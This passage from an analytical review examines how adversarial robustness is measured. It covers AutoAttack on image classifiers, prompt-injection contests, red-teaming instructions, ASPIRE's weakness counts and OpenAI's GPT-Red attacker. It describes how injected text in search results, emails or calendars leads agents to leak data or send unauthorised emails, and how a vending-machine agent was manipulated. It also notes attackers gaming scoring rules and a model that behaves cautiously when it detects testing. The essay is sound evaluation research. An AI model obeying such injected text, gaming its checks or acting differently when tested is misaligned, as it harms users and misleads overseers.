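The new loss deals with a specific fault. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but the usual loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. PGD then fails for a reason that has nothing to do with robustness. Croce and Hein's loss is

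$$\text{loss} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

where *s*<sub>correct</sub> is the score of the correct class, *s*<sub>wrong</sub> is the highest score of any other class, and *s*<sub>first</sub> and *s*<sub>third</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 12 and the next two score 9 and 2, the loss is −3/10. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −3/10, so the attack can still make progress. AutoAttack uses a slightly different version that aims at one wrong label at a time.

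The next table gives some of the robust accuracies that Croce and Hein measured. The last row covers a defence that Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020.

| Defence and images | APGD, usual loss | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Mądry's adversarial training, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
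| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and the strongest on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence designed to destroy the gradient. FAB did not fool the k-Winners-Take-All network on any image the network had labelled correctly. The attack using the usual loss was almost useless against Pang and colleagues' defence, which two of the other attacks broke completely.

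Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers that don't use randomness. Used alone, the attack with the new loss brought accuracy below the published figure for 45 of them, FAB for 39, the attack with the usual loss for 21 and Square Attack for 17. Together, the four attacks brought it below the published figure for 48 and came within 0.03 percentage points of that figure for the other one.

But the attacks mostly fooled any given classifier on the same images. In Croce and Hein's main results, all four attacks together never lowered accuracy more than about two percentage points below the best single attack. Variety helped because at least one attack worked well against each defence, and a tester can't know in advance which one it will be.

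A fixed set of attacks still misses weaknesses. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.5%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues, using an attack designed for that defence, reduced an adversarially trained version to 0.16%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews two later studies. In one, a newer attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In the other, researchers tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models and counted the worst result, which was below random guessing. Talluri's summary is second-hand and not always careful. For example, Talluri claims that reported robustness was more than ten points too high for most of the models Croce and Hein tested, when this was true of only 13 of the 49 models without randomness.

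The nine-attack study points out that AutoAttack's four methods all use the same measure of how much an image has changed. They don't test attacks such as rotating the image. A defence's designers could fairly reply that rotation is also outside their threat model, but their users may still care about it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defences, accounts for attacks that lower accuracy further than AutoAttack does. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy known under any attack.

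### People and automated search

In work on language models, Nasr and colleagues compared the participants in their online contest with their automated search attack. The contest had over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in an AgentDojo task, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. The researchers had also run the search attack on 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence.

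| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search attack, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The 100% figure is the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. Nasr and colleagues point out that many people tried each scenario, though usually fewer than 500, while the search attack had a single run. The number of attempts alone could explain such a difference, because a method that rarely works for one person will often work for at least one of several hundred. It would be fairer to pool as many runs of the search as there were participants, and they expect that repeated runs would help the search significantly.

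Of the three people compared individually with the automated search, the best beat it by only six percentage points, or about two scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The study gives good evidence that a single automated run misses attacks that a crowd can find, but it doesn't show how much of the crowd's advantage came from variety.

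The contest's other results also depended on who was attacking. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard filter was protecting it. A filter that only blocks text shouldn't make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who tried each version and how hard they tried. The prize rules may also have affected the results. Shorter successful attacks scored more, and the shortest in each challenge won $200. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation, but the rule also gave people a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked.

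A single attacker can also try more or less varied attacks. Nasr and colleagues' search grouped its candidate texts by length and by how different they were from one another, then kept the best in each group instead of only the best overall. This worked better than a simpler version in a few settings, but they doubt the choice matters much.

### How instructions narrow the search

People with very different habits may still look in the same places if they work from the same instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from a general request to make the AI behave badly to detailed rules about a single area of risk.

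They then used a language model as the attacker to test how much the instructions matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. This made 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five open-weight models. This made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

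Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which changed them by a factor of 1.31. The most effective level of detail depended on the case. On GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm in general, but about 5% when they named a narrower type, probably because the model's safeguards are strictest against the most obvious dangers. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best overall.

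Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them), but only particular sets of instructions had examples, so something else in those sets may have caused the difference. The experiment also involved no human testers. It measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were, so it gives only indirect evidence that instructions narrow what testers look for. Feffer and colleagues conclude that when an exercise finds few harms of some kind, the reason may be the instructions as well as the model.

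*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about what testers look for. In an exercise at Google DeepMind, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model. Each tester received a randomly generated assignment, such as a rule to get the model to break and sometimes a demographic group to target. Weidinger and colleagues then took similar numbers of conversations from this exercise, an earlier one at Anthropic, an event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and ordinary users who had flagged a model's behaviour. They grouped the combined conversations by similarity into 20 themes. The table shows how many conversations fell into four of the themes.

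| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Passwords and account security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| All 20 themes | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

Each exercise concentrated on themes that the others hardly touched. STAR's emphasis on bias follows from its assignments, but the other differences could also come from the people, the models or the prizes. Advice and recommendations, the theme that users flagged most often, accounts for only 88 conversations across the three exercises. Users may have been complaining about poor advice rather than dangerous advice, so the low count isn't necessarily a failure of the exercises. But more attempts under the same instructions would probably not have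 filled the gap. Weidinger and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming in general, noting that many attackers may exploit the same weakness.

Attackers may also share a test setting. Kaur considers a model that recognises when it is being tested and then follows a single cautious policy. The tests could then reveal only how the model behaves under that policy, however varied the attackers were.

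### Counting distinct weaknesses

An attacker who repeats one trick can have a high success rate, so *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct weaknesses as well as successes. The paper describes a program, also called ASPIRE, that looks for prompt injections against AI agents. The paper defines a weakness as a combination of a harmful consequence, a method and a place where the attacker can plant text. For example, a false to-do item (the method) in a calendar (the place) might cause the agent to send an unauthorised email (the consequence). Repeated successes with the same combination count as one weakness.

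Two language-model components propose ASPIRE's tests. One explores combinations it has not yet confirmed, and the other exploits combinations that already look promising. He et al. tried them separately and together.

| Version | Tests that succeeded | Distinct weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploiting component has a higher success rate than the exploring one, but it found less than a third as many weaknesses. Like attacker B among the ten test cases, it looks weaker when judged by what it adds. The gain from 81 to 96 is harder to interpret. Each component can propose up to eight tests per round, so unless the single-component versions were allowed more, the combined version ran more tests, and some of the gain may come from the extra testing.

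He and colleagues also measured how evenly the successes were spread over categories. One of their measures is the probability that two successes chosen at random belong to different categories,

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of successes in category *k*. If nine of ten successes are of one kind and one is of another, *D* is 0.18, and if they split evenly between the two kinds, it is 0.5. (He and colleagues apply a small correction for sample size.) With Gemini 3.7 Flash running the attack, *D* was 0.74 for consequences, compared with 0.48 for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. For methods, the two models were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.66. The smaller model used as wide a range of methods but caused a narrower range of harm. Its success rate gave no hint of this on one of the two benchmarks, where it succeeded more often than the larger model (42.3% and 37.8%).

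Such counts depend on the choice of categories. Treating "send an email" and "forward an email" as separate consequences would raise the total without any new discovery, so counts from different studies aren't comparable unless they use the same list. He and colleagues designed both the attacker and the categories that make it look thorough, and nobody outside the team has repeated the test, so their result has the same problem as a defence that only its authors have attacked.

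*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, counting unique, confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time and recording how many of six threat categories an attack reaches. It also measures how much each finding differs from known attacks, and experts check a sample for false alarms.

### Testers' backgrounds

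People with different experience would probably try different attacks. Weidinger and colleagues argue that testers tend to draw on their own lives, and note that most testers in earlier exercises were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. They recruited a more even mix for STAR, and members of a demographic group carried out half of the attacks that targeted that group.

The benefit they emphasise, though, is that ratings were more sensitive when the people judging the model's answers were matched to the targeted group. Any success rate that relies on human judgement can therefore change with the raters, even if the attacks stay the same. This finding doesn't show that a mixed group of attackers finds more weaknesses.

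There is less evidence about professional expertise. STAR's medical professionals and fact-checkers rated answers in their own fields, so their results don't show whether a doctor would find medical failures that other testers miss. Nasr and colleagues report that contest participants ranged from highly skilled to inexperienced, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, too few for the researchers to relate success to any particular kind of experience. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena attracted hundreds of volunteers, but they may have had similar skills and interests. To measure the effect of background, researchers would have to give a team with similar backgrounds and a team with mixed backgrounds the same hours, pay and instructions, and count the distinct weaknesses each team finds.

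## Can a trained AI attacker take the place of outsiders?

After breaking 13 defences by hand in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues did not think any tool could automate the design of adaptive attacks. Such a tool would let a company attack every new version of its model without recruiting anyone. By 2026, at least two companies, Gray Swan and OpenAI, had trained language models to design such attacks. Trained attackers can make weak tests much stronger, but if the same company trains the attacker and builds the defence, the defence is still being tested by the company that built it.

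### Assembling attacks from known parts

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work for image classifiers. They noticed that adaptive attacks keep reusing the same techniques, so they collected these in a library. It contains attack algorithms, such as PGD and AutoAttack's four methods, and objectives, such as the score matching that defeated the Odds detector. It also contains ways of making a network easier to attack, including the smooth substitutes from the 2018 study.

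The program first tries removing or replacing parts of the network, and keeps the change that most helps a standard attack. It uses the simplified network to generate altered images, but counts an image as a success only if it also fools the real classifier. Next, the program tries many combinations of algorithm, settings and objective on a few images. It keeps the best quarter, tests them on twice as many images, and repeats this until one attack is left. It then sets aside the images on which that attack succeeded and searches for another attack on the rest, so each new attack targets images the earlier ones missed.

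Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defences. For ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better. It sometimes did well with old attacks that can evade a detector because they are weak.

This only partly answers Tramèr and colleagues. The program automates the trial and error, but Yao and colleagues left the invention of new attacks to experts, calling it a creative process that can't be fully automated. A flawed defence will pass if breaking it requires a technique that isn't in the library.

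### Revising an attack over several rounds

Language models can automate attacks differently, by reading the response to a failed attempt and writing a better attack. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this helps. Their benchmark, presented at ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios in which one model does a job such as auditing suppliers or answering support tickets while another tries to manipulate it. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's answer after each one, while the defender starts afresh every time. Three commercial models, none specially trained to attack, played both roles, and each defended in 315 contests.

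| Model under attack | Attacker succeeded in the first round | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A tester who allowed only one round would have found almost nothing, and the success rate was still rising at round 15. (Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract on the conference's website.)

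Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers, but none of 36 when they had 15 attempts without that history. The test was small, though. Jain and colleagues had also revised their scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which probably made the difference between the first and last rounds larger than it would be on arbitrary tasks.

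The attacker also did worse when the defender could remember earlier rounds, winning 17 of 54 contests instead of 31. The setting without memory is realistic, because someone who plants instructions in a series of emails will often face an agent that doesn't remember the previous ones.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained for this kind of revision (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red is a language model that mainly writes prompt injections. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models, and calls this the largest documented safety training run. Milad Nasr, who led the attacks on 12 defences in 2025, helped design GPT-Red.

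OpenAI used self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. In each round, a defender model carries out an ordinary task, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code. The training program chooses a place where the attacker, GPT-Red, may write, such as one search result, and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text in that place. It can then test draft attacks on the defender and revise them based on the results, which often include the probabilities the defender assigned to its own output. When GPT-Red submits its final attack, the program discards the drafts, inserts that attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue.

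GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing every task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible one. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

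An attacker trained this way will also learn to cheat if cheating is rewarded. GPT-Red may change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and never a privileged file such as the user's standing instructions. Ordinary programs and language models check for violations, and an invalid attack gets no reward. For some tasks, the checks also require the attack to stay within a length limit or match the format of the tool's normal output. In the jailbreak tasks, they reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change such as translation. They also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

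Wallace and colleagues say they made sure that these checks are highly effective, but they describe only a qualitative review and give no error rate. They also report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguities in a rule or in the program that checked whether the defender had followed it. Some of the attacks counted as successes therefore probably beat the scoring rather than the defender, like the tricks that Nasr and colleagues had to remove from their results for StruQ.

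The choice of defenders affected how varied the attacks were. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it had to find each one's weaknesses. An attacker trained against nine fixed models found attacks that often worked on one model but failed on others. Attackers also became narrower when the defenders weren't learning too. In the final run, GPT-Red faced a range of OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5.

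### What GPT-Red can do

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red in scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which were not part of its training. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as the human participants when it had to write an attack without testing it, and better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 and far better than the human average.

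An average over hundreds of people includes the weakest participants, so this result doesn't show that GPT-Red beats the best of them or would find everything the group found. In the 2025 contest, the participants together did much better than any individual who tried every scenario. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that people may find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would not consider. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against models from the same family as GPT-5.1.

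Two other tests differed more from the training set-up. In the first, GPT-Red worked through ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, applying lessons from one task to the next. The untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. In the second, GPT-Red attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from an outside company, Andon Labs. It received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This is only one case, but few authors have tested their attacks on a working product that someone else built.

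### Training and testing with the same attacker

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more robust. It had trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. It trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, then tested that model in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who or what wrote the attacks? | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
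| Strong attacks, data sets and a whole subject area kept out of training | GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks in the Arena's scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Recorded attacks of one type that had nearly always beaten GPT-5.1 | A related OpenAI attacker | No | GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks from the 2025 Arena | People | No | None succeeded, after the correction of one scoring error |

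In the first test, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one data set in every subject area and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 improved on these tests, which shows that it did more than memorise particular attacks. But the figure of under 4% doesn't hold everywhere, since attacks in some of the held-out sets still got through far more often.

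Only one test in the table used an attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6, and that attacker had also supplied GPT-5.6's training data. To see why this matters, suppose a model has 100 flaws and GPT-Red can find 80 of them. Training on GPT-Red's attacks repairs 76 of those 80 and none of the other 20.

| | Flaws in the model | Flaws GPT-Red can find | Share of flaws it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 20% |
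| After training | 24 | 4 | 83% |

The training has helped a lot, removing 76% of the flaws, but GPT-Red's count has fallen by 95%. GPT-Red is as capable as before, but it is now a much worse test of this model because training has removed mainly the flaws it can detect. In the notation used earlier, *m* has risen. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because GPT-5.6 also improved in areas its training left out, and training on one attack may repair flaws that GPT-Red never found.

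The figure of under 4% may also be low because GPT-Red had not yet adapted to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current methods, and rose again when the attacker found new ones. OpenAI could check whether the same would happen here by training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and seeing how far its success rate rises.

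Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved". They add that GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations of several turns and jailbreaks, so a low success rate there would be weaker evidence of robustness. They say excessive refusal should be measured but publish no figures for it, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.6's robustness comes with more refusals of legitimate work.

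The same problem can arise with outside testers. Before releasing Beam, Reflection paid two companies for 1,500 hours of human red-teaming and trained the model on the failures they found. This was a sensible use of the results, but it means that another round of testing by the same team would be weaker evidence than a first round by a new team.

### Which checks does OpenAI report?

The most direct check would be to test the defence against an attacker that took no part in training it. OpenAI reports doing this in part. Some of the recorded attacks it tested GPT-5.6 on came from other in-house training runs and from simpler attackers, but they were fixed texts. An attacker that could adapt, and whose attacks OpenAI had never used in training, would be a much better test. OpenAI could build one itself, ideally from a different base model.

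Using another company's attacker would also remove OpenAI's control over the goals, the environments and the scoring. Wallace and colleagues report no such test, but Anthropic included GPT-5.6 in the figures it published with Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against Sol in 3.1% of single attempts. This is close to OpenAI's own figure, which gives some support to GPT-Red as a measuring tool, although the two tests differed. Within 15 attempts, however, attackers broke Sol in a fifth of cases, and Luna more than twice as often. Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues also don't separate the versions of GPT-5.6, so it isn't clear whether all of them had the same training.

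The third check is a contest in which people attack the hardened model itself. OpenAI reports only replays of attacks that people had written against older models. Jain and colleagues tested such replays by running each recorded attack from 62 successful contests three times against each of their three models. The attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. An attack written for one model will therefore usually fail on another, even if nobody has hardened the second model. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise resisted nearly all of the Arena's recorded attacks, although participants who could adapt their attacks had broken it in about a third of the scenarios.

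OpenAI also replayed attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attacked each other's prompts. GPT-5.6 resisted them better than GPT-5.1 did. Wallace and colleagues class this as an external test. The attacks came from outsiders, but Sam Toyer, who led the work on the game, also helped lead the GPT-Red project. Results for GPT-5.6 from the Arena's more recent rounds would be better evidence than any replay.

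### Attackers built on different models

A company could try to get some of the benefit of outsiders by running several attackers built on different base models. Jain and colleagues report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. However, they counted two inputs as distinct unless the scenario and the text were exactly the same, and the combined totals (25, 30 and 53) equal the number of successful contests against each defender. The count therefore shows only that no two successful inputs were identical, not that different models find different weaknesses.

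The three attackers together also had three times as many contests as the best one alone. The best attackers succeeded 15, 16 and 24 times. At the same rate, three times as many contests would have given them about 45, 48 and 72 successes, more than the three attackers achieved together. Many of those successes might have exploited the same weakness, but the published count isn't enough to tell.

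He et al. provide more useful evidence. They ran their attack program, ASPIRE, with four base models against the same agent, which used Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows the share of tests in AgentDojo's four applications in which the attack succeeded.

| Attacker's base model | Banking | Slack | Travel | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.3% | 46.8% | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 27.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 26.6% |
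| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 41.0% | 12.4% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.3% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 39.2% |

The attacker based on DeepSeek was by far the worst in Slack and the best in Workspace. A company that used only this attacker would have thought its agent was fairly safe in Slack, even though the attacker based on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded there nearly half the time. The base model clearly affects where an attacker succeeds. But each attacker chose its own tests, and He and colleagues don't report which weaknesses only one attacker found, so it is unknown how many successes each model added.

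The best attacker overall was built on the same model as its target, but this pattern did not hold for every target in the paper. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, an attacker built on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 58.8% of AgentDojo tests, compared with 53.7% for one built on DeepSeek itself. The results therefore don't support a general rule that would favour OpenAI's approach of starting from its own model.

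The people who write the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Jain and colleagues also held an open competition in which outsiders submitted attack and defence programs that all ran on the same small open model. The attacking programs' success rates varied by 23 percentage points. Outsiders can therefore contribute even if they use the same model as the developer, because they write different instructions and search differently.

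Safety training makes commercially available models refuse some requests to attack, which Jain and colleagues give as a reason to keep using people. A developer can avoid these refusals by using an internal version without that training, as OpenAI did in some of its experiments, but most outsiders can't.

### Who chooses what to attack?

OpenAI gave GPT-Red a goal and a place to write in every training round. Most published tests of AI agents also fix the user's task, the harmful goal and the place for the injected text in advance, so the attacker only searches for the wording. He et al. argue that this leaves many weaknesses untested. Two earlier automated attacks that only search for the wording succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against Gemini 3.7 Flash, although one had reached 68% on AgentDojo against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. ASPIRE, which also chooses the goal and the place, succeeded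 in up to 54.1%.

These rates measure different things, because ASPIRE can choose goals that look achievable and writes the user's harmless request, which a real attacker seldom controls. But that freedom isn't enough for an attack to succeed. A general-purpose attacking agent that could design and revise its own tests succeeded in none of them, and ASPIRE also had no successes without its map of how text can travel from an email or web page to an action. Still, the agent that looked almost perfectly secure in the fixed scenarios had dozens of weaknesses outside them.

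A developer could give a trained attacker the same freedom, but would still decide which tools and data the simulated agent has and what counts as harm. An outsider who attacks the finished product can test those decisions too, for instance by reaching the agent through a channel missing from the simulation.
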